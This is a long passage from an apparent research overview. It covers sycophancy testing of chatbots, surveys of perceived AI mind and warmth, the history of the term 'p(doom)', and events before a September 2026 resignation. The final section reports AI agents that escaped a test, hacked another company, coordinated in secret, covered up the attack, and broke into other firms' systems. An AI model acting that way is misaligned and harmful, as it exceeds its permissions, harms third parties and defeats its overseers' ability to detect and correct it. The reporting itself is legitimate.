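Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with Spiral-Bench's from mid-August. In August, GPT-5's harmful behaviours scored roughly ten times as high as its helpful ones. By October the ratio had reversed, although the API version name was the same. A difference in how the two teams ran the test could explain this, but that is less likely because GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two dates. OpenAI probably changed the model or something attached to it without changing the name.

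The audit's scores don't describe ordinary conversations, because Kimi K2 had instructions to let itself be led into delusional thinking. The assistants often disagreed about sycophancy in individual replies (a correlation of 0.21), and the audit used temporary chats, which leave out ChatGPT's memory. Both models were no longer on ChatGPT's menu by the time the audit appeared, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT still flattered people in September 2026.

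### Smaller checks

Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) compares Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 on 150 programming and design tasks. The company's testers ran both models in the same tool, so a difference in results is hard to attribute to a filter or a changed default. They found the results more complicated than "newer and cheaper means better".

In TechRadar's much smaller test, writer Becca Caddy tried five ways of getting ChatGPT to flatter and agree with her. Tom's Guide had earlier put five such prompts to three chatbots and found Gemini 3.0 the most agreeable every time, while ChatGPT-5.1 generally held firm and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently pushed back. Anyone can easily repeat tests like these to see whether a chatbot will praise a bad idea. But five prompts on current models can't show whether flattery has risen or fallen, and obvious bait may miss the subtle kind.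 Caddy also asked whether ChatGPT had become less sycophantic or its flattery was just harder to spot.

Differences in settings can also make comparisons unreliable. Komando (2026) reports in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* that ChatGPT has had five tone controls since December 2025 and that most people have never opened them. Two people who disagree about ChatGPT's manner may be using different settings, and one of them may have forgotten changing theirs.

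The most common mistake is to try a prompt only once. When Grush repeated the same prompts for the alien story in a new conversation, Sonnet 5 wrote it without objection. Suppose an unchanged model refuses a certain request 30 per cent of the time. Someone who tries it once in spring and once in summer has a 21 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.3) of getting an answer and then a refusal, and will naturally conclude that the model has become stricter.

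Twenty attempts on each model, in fresh chats with memory off and the same tone settings, are far more informative. If the old model refuses twice and the new one 12 times, a gap that large would occur by chance in only about two of a thousand comparisons. Running the same prompts through the API without a system prompt helps show whether the model or the app is responsible. If the complaint is about tone, a friend can grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

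## What surveys find about AI's perceived mind, warmth and trustworthiness

People who post about a preachy or fawning chatbot usually have a complaint, whereas surveys also reach satisfied users and people who don't use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 members of a probability panel, found that 51 per cent of American adults did not use chatbots in February 2026. So when a poll asks the whole public what AI is like, about half of the answers come from people who know chatbots mainly at second hand.

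ChatGPT was by far the most widely used chatbot, at 44 per cent of adults, followed by Gemini at 24 per cent. Only 6 per cent used Claude. People mostly used chatbots to search for information (42 per cent of adults) or to do their jobs (38 per cent of those employed). Ten per cent of adults, or about one in five chatbot users, had used one for emotional support or advice, and 4 per cent, or about one in twelve users, for companionship. Few people thought chatbots had made them happier (8 per cent) or less happy (5 per cent).

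### How many people turn to chatbots for comfort

A survey three months later, reported in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), produced a much higher figure, classifying 27 per cent of American adult internet users as "companion users", meaning people who use AI for emotional or social purposes. The polling firm YouGov drew the sample from online panels and weighted it to resemble the population. The category is broader than Pew's two questions and the sample excludes people who are not online, so differences in method probably explain more of the gap than any change since February.

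The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), the Elon University group that ran the survey, then put its main questions to 1,000 companion users. Of these, 31 per cent considered their chatbot a friend, and another 15 per cent called the relationship "more complicated" than that. So about 8 per cent of adult internet users are companion users who consider a chatbot a friend. One respondent wrote, "I trust AI because he's completely aware of who I am" (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *From the 2026 survey*, 2026).

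Emotional use looks much rarer when researchers count conversations instead of people. OpenAI ran automated classifiers over nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions for *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a paper written with the MIT Media Lab, and found no sign of empathy, affection or support in the vast majority. This is compatible with the surveys, because someone who has 300 conversations a year and talks about a bad day in two of them counts as an emotional user in a survey, although fewer than 1 per cent of their conversations are emotional.

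OpenAI also looked at heavy users of ChatGPT's spoken version, defined as the 1,000 people who sent the most messages on a given day. Only a small group of them had conversations made up largely of emotional exchanges, and this group was more likely to agree with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend". The summary doesn't include the group's percentage, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users that spring, so even one in a thousand would be half a million people.

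The MIT Media Lab ran a controlled trial alongside this analysis. Nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. Some had prompts for personal conversations, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for. Some discussed impersonal subjects, such as remote work, and others talked about whatever they liked.

The engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness, but with less emotional dependence on the chatbot at moderate levels of use. Impersonal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. These findings don't fit well with the idea that people become dependent on a chatbot because it sounds warm or talks about feelings.

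People who used ChatGPT for longer each day did worse, as did those who saw it as a friend who could fit into their personal life. These are correlations, because the researchers did not assign people to either condition. Someone who is already struggling may both talk to a chatbot for longer and be more likely to see it as a friend.

### The character people see

*Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) comes closest to a survey of chatbots' character. In January 2025, 500 users of large language models, drawn from a probability panel, described the model they used most. The margin of error was about five percentage points.

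| How the model seems to behave | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Acts in a confident way | 57% |
| Provides constructive feedback | 52% |
| Acts like a good colleague | 45% |
| Shows a sense of humour | 32% |
| Cheers the user up | 25% |
| Expresses empathy | 22% |
| Responds sarcastically | 17% |
| Responds in a brusque or abrasive way | 9% |
| Responds in a jealous way | 7% |

Most users, then, saw the model more as a competent colleague than a friend. Few found it cold, though this was long before the 2026 complaints about Claude. Roughly a fifth had felt flattered and 21 per cent had felt manipulated, three months before the GPT-4o update that people publicly mocked for its flattery.

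About a third of users had spoken conversations with a model at least several times a week. They were more likely than people who never did to find the model funny, curious and cheering, but also to find it angry, brusque or jealous. The survey can't show whether talking aloud leads people to see more personality in a model, because people who already see a personality may be keener to talk.

Users largely trusted the models' answers. Seventy per cent were satisfied with the models' accuracy and 59 per cent with their fairness, but only 47 per cent with their care in following human ethics. Yet 23 per cent had made a significant mistake or bad decision because they relied on wrong information from a model. Satisfaction is also a weak guide to accuracy, because users don't notice every error. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, for example, half of the students saw no difference between a chatbot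 that corrected their mistakes and one that went along with them.

Trust in AI's answers does not seem to extend to the industry. In Pew's survey, 71 per cent of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew surveyed all adults while Rainie surveyed only users, so the comparison can't show how many people hold both views.

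### Whether people think AI has a mind

Rainie's questions are about how a model seems to act. Someone can say that a chatbot "expresses empathy" without believing that it feels anything. Psychologists therefore divide perceived mind into agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel).

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 American adults to rate AI systems, animals, people and objects on experience and agency. Each participant saw 13 of 26 entities, with a picture and a two-sentence description, and answered on scales from 0 to 100. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. Even the AI with the highest score for experience, a robot dog called Jennie, scored well below an ant. AI systems scored higher on agency, where the top scorer, a program that plays the board game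 Diplomacy, was level with a chicken.

Average ratings can hide a minority who think otherwise. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by a research group called the Sentience Institute, covered 3,500 people in the United States in 2021 and 2023. One in five American adults believed that some AI system was already sentient, and about 10 per cent believed this of ChatGPT (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*). This does not contradict Ladak and colleagues' finding, because if one person in ten gives ChatGPT a 40 for feeling and everyone else gives it a zero, the average is only 4.

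*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed forecasts. In May 2024, the researchers surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. They defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things from one's own point of view, and gave sight, hearing, pleasure and pain as examples. Some respondents estimated the probability that an AI with subjective experience would exist by given dates, while others named the year by which they thought that probability would reach given levels.

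| Median answer | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such an AI existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year when the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year when the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when the chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |
| Chance that it never happens | 10% | 25% |

The two groups largely agree, but the two versions of the question produced inconsistent answers. Members of the public who saw dates gave a 60 per cent chance by 2100, while those who saw probabilities thought the chance would reach 90 per cent by 2075. One likely reason is that people who had to name a year could not answer "never". The answers were closer in the middle of the range, with no statistically significant difference between versions in the year people thought the chance would reach 50 per cent.

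The word used for the mental capacity matters at least as much. Earlier in the same survey, 47 per cent of the public said that AI would never be capable of positive states such as pleasure or negative ones such as pain, and 52 per cent said it would never have emotions. These answers are hard to reconcile with a 60 per cent chance of subjective experience by 2100, under a definition that mentions pleasure and pain. Many people had probably not thought about the subject before, and any headline figure for how many "believe AI will be conscious" depends heavily on which word the pollster chose.

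Dreksler and colleagues also asked respondents to guess the median answer in each group.

| | Actual median | Researchers' guess | Public's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' chance by 2034 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Public's chance by 2034 | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Researchers' year for a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 |
| Public's year for a 50% chance | 2050 | 2040 | 2050 |

When the question was about 2034, both the public and researchers overestimated how strongly others, including those in their own group, expected AI with subjective experience. When the question asked for a year instead, the typical respondent judged their own group correctly but thought the other group expected such an AI 10 or 15 years sooner than it did. The public may assume that experts know something alarming, and researchers may assume that the public is credulous, but the survey did not test either explanation.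 The team also cautions that the pattern could come from the form of the question.

Researchers and the public disagreed about which tasks require subjective experience. Most of the public thought that an AI would need it to work as well as a human therapist or judge, or to write a complex book, but there was no task on the list for which most researchers thought so. Someone who holds the public's view and gets good advice from a chatbot has a reason to conclude that it feels something. Consistent with this, people in an earlier experiment that Ladak and colleagues cite rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after reading three of its replies.

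Both samples have weaknesses. Only 6.2 per cent of the invited researchers took part, although the email did not reveal the topic, so enthusiasts for machine consciousness had no special reason to answer. The public sample came from Prolific, where volunteers take surveys for pay. The survey is also more than two years old. The Sentience Institute ran another wave of AIMS in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*), but the results it published that year compared 2021 with 2023.

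### Whether warmth goes with worry

A chatbot that seems kind might make AI as a whole seem less threatening, but the chatbot might also seem more like a being with aims of its own. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59 per cent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14 per cent disagreed.

People who used generative AI more often were less inclined to agree, and more inclined to think that such systems would behave more morally. The team labelled this analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the links could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, familiarity may reassure people, or worried people may avoid chatbots.

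Comparisons between whole groups suggest the opposite. Adults under 30 are among the heaviest users of chatbots, yet in Pew's survey 48 per cent of them expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over. The Sentience Institute found that between 2021 and 2023 Americans became more likely both to see a mind in AI and to see AI as a threat. But the people who began to see a mind in AI may not be the ones who began to feel threatened by it, and young people who use chatbots may be less worried than young people who don't.

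People who are attached to a chatbot can still worry about AI's effects. Among Rainie and Husser's companion users, 57 per cent expected AI to increase isolation and loneliness and 47 per cent expected more mental health problems, as Lee (2026) reported for a Florida radio station. Only companion users answered these questions, so the results don't show whether they worry more or less than other people.

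Support for banning sentient AI is another possible sign of worry, but it varies widely between surveys. In AIMS, 69 per cent of Americans supported a ban. A year later, only 31 per cent of Dreksler and colleagues' public sample agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience, and 41 per cent disagreed. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in a year, so the difference probably comes mostly from the wording and the samples.

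Some Reddit users describe both attachment and fear. For *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from r/ChatbotAddiction, where people discuss compulsive use, and r/AIDangers, which is mostly about wider risks. They used language models to assign each post one main theme. One user had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot. Another was "genuinely terrified" after listening to experts on AI risk.

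Difficulties with self-control, including addiction, relapse and attempts to cope, accounted for 38.6 per cent of the posts. Existential risk and AI systems acting against human wishes accounted for 12.3 per cent. These shares depend on which communities were chosen, because including a forum about addiction raises the share of posts about addiction. The published counts add up to 1,185 posts, less than half of the collection. An automatic classifier found the most sadness in posts about self-control and the most fear in posts about losing control to AI or about technical failures. Zhu and colleagues did not check whether the same people wrote both kinds of post.

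None of these studies compared how warm each person finds their chatbot with how worried that person is about AI. The best individual-level evidence is the exploratory link between frequent use and less fear, but frequency of use is only a rough stand-in for warmth.

### No survey of named models

Our search found no representative survey of how people see the character of particular models, or of how those views change from one version to the next. Rainie came closest, by recording which models people used before asking about the traits of their main one. But the published results combine all the models, and a breakdown would have been of little use for the less widely used ones. Nine per cent of the sample used Claude, so at most 45 people could have described it, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

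Other surveys have different limitations. Rainie and Husser asked which chatbot people used most, but then asked whether "AI", rather than that chatbot, understood them and cared about their well-being. Ladak and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini as too similar to ChatGPT, though users who have switched between them over tone would disagree. A reputation poll that Axios (2026) published in May ranked Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th among highly visible American brands. It measured opinions of companies, which people may base on politics or news coverage without ever having used a model.

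Because of this gap, nobody can tell whether most ChatGPT users found GPT-4o warm or its successor cold, how many Claude users find it preachy, or whether ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 changed the public's impression of it for more than a few weeks. Surveys about "AI" can't answer these questions, because the average may stay the same while one model becomes colder and another warmer.

A survey the size of Pew's would be large enough, with about 2,250 ChatGPT users and 300 Claude users. Ignoring the effect of weighting, two such surveys, run before and after a new release, would usually detect a rise from 20 to 30 per cent in the share of Claude users who call it preachy. For ChatGPT, they would usually detect a change of three or four points.

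The harder problem is that many people don't know which model they are using, and ChatGPT has sometimes switched models mid-conversation. The companies know which model was used, so they could ask a random sample of users the same few questions about tone after a conversation and publish the answers for each model.

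## How "p(doom)" travelled from a forum to the newspapers

People's impressions of AI's danger depend partly on the words used for it. One of the most widespread is "p(doom)", a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term first appeared on LessWrong, a forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded for people who want to reason better. Its users discuss AI risk at great length and often attach percentages to their opinions. They also differ from the general public. Among the 558 who answered the forum's 2023 survey, the median age was 29, nearly nine in ten were male at birth, and more than half worked in computing.

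### From a sceptic's comment to a stock question

The programmer Tim Tyler, the first person known to use the term, thought that people exaggerated the danger. In May 2009 he wondered in a LessWrong comment why p(doom) had been "so consistently overestimated". He meant the end of the world in general, and his examples included the Doomsday Clock and a book by the astronomer Martin Rees. He suspected that the forecasters wanted attention, and wrote that "Doom sells". The next year, in a comment that other users voted down, he applied the term to AI and advised readers not to get their p(doom) from an organisation that wanted their money to save the world.

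It is unclear whether the modern term descends from Tyler's. A LessWrong user searched for later examples, and the earliest they found was from late 2021, when the AI researcher Rohin Shah used the term in a published discussion. Shah may have picked it up in private conversation or coined it independently, since P( ) is the standard notation for probability and "doom" is an obvious word to put in it.

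The term spread beyond these circles in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023), an Australian report from July, described experts asking one another "What's your p(doom)?" In early December Kevin Roose, the columnist whose chat with Bing had produced a declaration of love, wrote about the term in the New York Times. The next day Business Insider summarised his article and compared p(doom) with "rizz", Oxford's word of the year. Fast Company published *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric. Here's how to calculate your score* (2023) the same day.

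By then people were using the question to start conversations at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area. Lina Khan, who headed the US Federal Trade Commission, put her own figure at about 15 per cent. In 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label p(doom) Records. The Strategist, published by an Australian security think tank, used the term without irony in its coverage of a policy conference in Sydney. A magazine article, *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025), called the question "almost common" inside Silicon Valley and even outside it. The question reached a far larger audience in September 2026, when a researcher's resignation post set off public alarm about extinction.

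### A probability with parts missing

In a textbook, P(A) is the probability of an event A, written as a number from 0 to 1. The notation is useful only if everyone knows what A is. A full statement about AI would need an event, a date and any conditions:

P(event by a certain date | conditions),

where the vertical bar means "given that". "The probability that AI kills everyone by 2100, given that companies build superintelligence" has all three. People who state a p(doom) usually give only the number.

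The notation also suggests a measurement that nobody can make. If a weather forecaster often gives a 10 per cent chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rains on about one in ten of those days. An existential catastrophe can happen at most once, so a p(doom) is a degree of belief that can't be checked against a similar record. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) said there is no scientific way to determine the odds. People can still act sensibly on a degree of belief, and someone who puts the danger at 50 per cent has reason to want different policies from someone who puts it at one in a million.

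The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told ABC News how he had arrived at his p(doom) of about 20 per cent. He thought there was a 50 per cent chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade. He put the chance that AI or its users would turn on humanity at scale at more than 50 per cent, and the chance of holding off such attacks at perhaps 50. ABC News did not print the arithmetic, but if the second figure is 80 per cent, the three steps multiply to his answer:

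0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2.

The first factor depends on the deadline. If human-level AI were certain to arrive eventually and the other figures stayed the same, Bengio's p(doom) would be 40 per cent, even though he would think the technology no more dangerous.

The choice of event can matter even more. Suppose two people both see a 90 per cent chance that AI will permanently take control of the future from humans, including a 5 per cent chance that it kills everyone. One counts any permanent loss of control as doom and reports a p(doom) of 90, while the other counts only extinction and reports 5. Their forecasts are identical, but a listener will take the first for an alarmist and the second for an optimist. They may disagree about whether a comfortable life under AI's control would be acceptable, but their numbers make this look like a disagreement about what will happen.

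*Disambiguating Doom*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes between billions of deaths, extinction and the loss of much of the future's value, any of which could count as doom. *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible, for the mildest outcome they would still call doom. The options included an AI that keeps about a thousand people alive on a space station forever. Around 80 per cent of the 21 people who answered did not count disempowerment as doom. The median estimate was 15 per cent for mass loss of life and another 15 per cent for disempowerment without it, so counting both as doom would roughly double a typical estimate. With so few volunteers, the poll shows only that definitions differ among people who know the term well.

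Lists of famous people's p(doom)s put answers to different questions in a single column. All five people below are prominent in AI.

| Who and when | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | About 50% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | 10–20%, or over 50% | An existential catastrophe, with or without allowing for other experts' views |
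| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Irving, 2026 | 50% | Doom, if someone creates superintelligence |

A headline in the Independent reported Christiano's figure as a 50 per cent chance that AI "ends in 'doom'", but he put the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20 per cent. Hinton's two figures also get quoted separately. His own impression is that the risk is above 50 per cent, but he lowers it to 10 to 20 per cent after taking account of people who disagree with him. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes the higher figure, while Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the lower one.

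### The argument over whether to drop it

LessWrong's users have argued at length twice about abandoning the term "p(doom)", in January 2024 and again about two years later. Its defenders say that giving a number forces people to commit to a position. Researchers who privately think humanity will probably not survive can be cheerful, and if someone asks how serious the risk is, they say "high", as a climate scientist might about a very different danger. Asking them for a percentage usually makes their view clear.

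Liron Shapira, who hosts the show Doom Debates, asks every guest for a p(doom). He grants that the difference between 30 and 70 per cent is hardly worth arguing about. But more than a third of his guests either reject the question or give a figure far below 10 per cent, and he finds that their views on policy often follow from this. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark's figure was above 90 per cent and Ball's was below 0.1 per cent. Shapira thought this explained most of their disagreement about policy. He says the answer gives about one bit of information, the equivalent of a yes or no, but he considers that information important.

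Critics mainly object that "p(doom)" is ambiguous. Some defenders reply that "I'm worried about AI risk" is just as vague, and that anyone asking the question can define doom. Critics answer that people know a worry is vague, whereas "40 per cent" sounds precise, so two people can misunderstand each other without noticing. I find the critics more convincing about headlines than about conversations, because a newspaper reader can't ask Christiano what he meant.

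An average p(doom) also counts some opinions twice when it includes figures like Hinton's lower one, which already reflect other people's views. Suppose people are guessing how many beans are in a jar, and the first writes down 1,000. An expert who would have guessed 5,000 sees this and writes 3,000 instead. The expert's revised guess may be wiser, but an average of the two now counts the first person's error twice.

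Even without this problem, it is hard to tell from someone's p(doom) what they have learned. A gloomy person might start with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of doom, and a cheerful one with odds of 9 to 1 against it. Suppose both read about a promising safety technique and judge it 11 times more likely in a world that survives than in one that doesn't. The gloomy person's probability of doom falls from 99 to 90 per cent, and the cheerful person's from 10 to 1 per cent. Their numbers are still far apart, but asking what changed their minds would show that they drew the same lesson from the evidence.

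Some critics also think the question encourages fatalism, because it treats people who can affect the outcome as spectators. Someone may give a low p(doom) because they expect governments to slow AI down, and a listener may take the low number as a reason not to act. Defenders answer that almost nobody can change the odds much alone; one put his own influence at less than a hundredth of a percentage point. That is a fair reply for most people, but it is weak for the head of an AI company, whose forecast that rivals won't slow down may help make it true.

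The remaining objection is about how the term sounds to outsiders. The post that began the 2024 argument called "p(doom)" a badge of membership and an easy target for mockery, since it expresses an unfamiliar claim in unfamiliar notation. The post recommended plain language for general audiences, such as "We're gambling with our lives". Another user replied that the belief that AI may well kill everyone is a far stronger badge and an easier target than any notation. The author answered that people often respond to a phrase and its associations more than to the idea.

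The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* mocks p(doom) as a "pseudo-scientific" way to state a belief. The article also makes fun of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, so its ridicule did not depend on the term alone. The post's author described the case against the term as speculation based on many arguments on Twitter, and nobody in either debate offered a test. Zvi Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer who criticised OpenAI's account of its sycophantic update, defended the term as catchy enough to make people think about a subject they would otherwise ignore, but this claim is also untested.

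Outsiders who understand the number may still take it differently from how the speaker meant it. Axios points out that a researcher may use 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would board a plane with those odds of disaster. The comparison is fair, but it supports the outsiders more than the article suggests, because being very unsure whether a plane will crash is also a good reason not to board it.

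### How "doomer" became the opponents' word

By July 2023, people were already using "doomer" to dismiss those who feared an AI catastrophe. ABC News reported that sceptics called this kind of thinking "doomerism". Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, called the idea that AI might wipe out humanity "preposterously ridiculous". Effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, have used "doomer" in online arguments, along with "decels", meaning people who want to slow it down.

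The label "doomer" mixes a forecast with a view about policy. Business Insider wrote that people with a high p(doom) are doomers, who think that "AI is developing too fast and recklessly". But a person can hold one of these opinions without the other. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI scientist, told ABC News that he was not very worried about superintelligence but wanted to pause the deployment of AI because people would misuse it. Someone can also expect disaster and oppose a pause because they think it would fail. Some people in the field have therefore proposed separate words for what a person expects and what they want done, such as "AGI eventualist" for someone who wants human-level AI to be built later.

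"Doomer" also makes a varied group sound like a single faction, so a bad argument from one member can discredit the rest. The word has softened somewhat with use. A magazine used "doomers" in a 2025 headline as an ordinary description, and Shapira billed himself as the "AI doomer" in one of his debates. It can still be an insult, as it was in The Spectator.

### What researchers have measured about the insiders

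As newspapers started writing about p(doom), discussion on LessWrong was shifting towards more immediate dangers. A study of the forum covered posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" from the year before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and the year after. After reading a sample closely, the researchers distinguished abstract risks, such as a superintelligence that destroys humanity in pursuit of its own goals, from tangible ones, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware.

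They wrote 32 example sentences for each kind of risk and used a small language model to measure how similar in meaning each of 884 posts was to every example. A post's score for each kind was

0.7 × (similarity to the closest example) + 0.3 × (average similarity to all the examples),

and the higher score decided the label. On 40 posts that three people had also labelled and discussed, the classifier matched their agreed answer 85 per cent of the time. Any two of the people had agreed with each other about 80 per cent of the time before the discussion, so the categories themselves are blurry.

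The share of posts about tangible risks rose from 28.5 per cent before ChatGPT to 39.5 per cent after it. The shift was still clear (0.41 standard deviations) in a stricter analysis that left out ambiguous posts. The shift around GPT-4's release in March 2023 was smaller, at 0.29, and was not statistically significant when the researchers kept only the clearest posts. The two releases were less than four months apart, so their effects are hard to separate, and there was no comparison forum to show what would have happened without them. Most posts were still about abstract risks at the end.

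The researchers concluded that the forum had not split into camps, because 94 per cent of authors had written both kinds of post. That figure is surprisingly high for a collection with only about two posts per author. Anyone who wrote just one post cannot have written both kinds, so the calculation may leave many authors out. Among the most clear-cut posts, the share who had written both kinds fell to 2.3 per cent, but few authors had two such posts. The study found no sign of a split, but it would have had trouble detecting one.

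AI experts outside this community often don't share its vocabulary. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers. The 111 who responded rated how well they knew four AI safety terms.

| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
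| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | AIs with different goals tend to want the same things along the way, such as staying switched on | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Building AI to pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser | 77% | 8% |

The paper's abstract gives the 21 per cent as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but this is too low, since 37 per cent knew at least a little about it.

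People who knew the terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI", compared with 41 per cent of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that the catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

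The survey can't establish this. Worried people have more reason to learn the vocabulary. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, who knew the terms and rejected the idea that the risks are overstated, and they could account for much of the correlation. The 15 per cent is also only about four people. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI, and found no clear difference in how far their opinions moved. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that information alone would make sceptics worry. People unfamiliar with the terms were not necessarily indifferent to the risks, since 77 per cent of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

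*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines the reasons people give for their views on AI when they have hours to explain them. It uses the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, on which many leading AI researchers have appeared. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Two models did every task independently, and a third combined their answers.

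They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They paired the arguments for each optimistic conclusion with those for each pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker, and looked for points where the two sides contradicted each other. They then picked out the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the others were settled.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises in the paired arguments | Share of root disagreements |
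|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

LeCun, for example, has put his p(doom) below 0.01 per cent, while Roman Yampolskiy has put his above 99.9 per cent. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they broadly agree on what AI can do today. They disagree about whether its abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether humanity could recover from a serious failure, but a reader could not learn this from the two numbers alone.

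The remaining root disagreements, about 4 per cent, concern definitions, which seems to weaken the complaint that people who argue about doom talk past each other. But the method looks for incompatible claims about the same proposition, so it could miss two guests who use one word for different things. Guests also left about 40 per cent of their definitions unstated, so the models had to infer them. A long interview gives guests time to explain what they fear, which they can't do by giving only a percentage.

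Fridman chose the guests, who are much more scientific than the public, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Koçak and colleagues had two people check the extracted arguments for only thirty speakers. The guests never debated most of the people the study paired them with, and debate might have resolved some of the contradictions.

### The unmeasured spread to a wider public

All three studies concern people who already talk or write about AI for a living or as a serious hobby. No one appears to have published a count of how often "p(doom)" or "doomer" occurs on X, Reddit, YouTube or television, and no survey appears to have asked the public whether they know what the terms mean. Zhu and colleagues' collection of Reddit posts, for example, shows that people discuss existential risk there, but not which words they use for it.

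The history of the term's spread therefore rests on journalists' impressions, which conflict. In August 2025 a magazine reported that people were asking each other for their p(doom) even outside Silicon Valley. Seven months later, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced a podcast episode with the claim that "we just stopped talking about the end of the world". Both could be true if the term was becoming more familiar to journalists and people in technology while everyone else lost interest.

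A search of dated posts and broadcasts would show when use of "p(doom)" rose, though many of the mentions might be jokes or explanations of the term. To find out how many people understand it, a pollster could ask members of a probability panel to define it in their own words. Asking which terms people recognise from a list would be easier, but the list should include an invented term, because some people say they recognise terms they have never heard.

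## The resignation post of September 2026 and the spread of extinction talk

Until September 2026, most people who talked about AI killing everyone worked in the field or followed it closely. Then Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. Within a week, senators, television presenters and the US president were arguing about human extinction.

### The warnings that came first

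In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed. The signatories warned that AI could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but their statement did not mention extinction.

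Late that month OpenAI reported that some of its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In late August METR, an independent research group that OpenAI had brought in to investigate, published a fuller account. According to the summary of its 91-page report in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and then tried to cover it up, using secret message boards they had built. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems.

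On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to pause the most advanced AI development. That weekend, OpenAI published several blog posts expressing worry. According to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026), Pachocki used one of them, "An Alien Mind", to warn about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and to say that the world had done little to prepare for it.

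### The week, day by day

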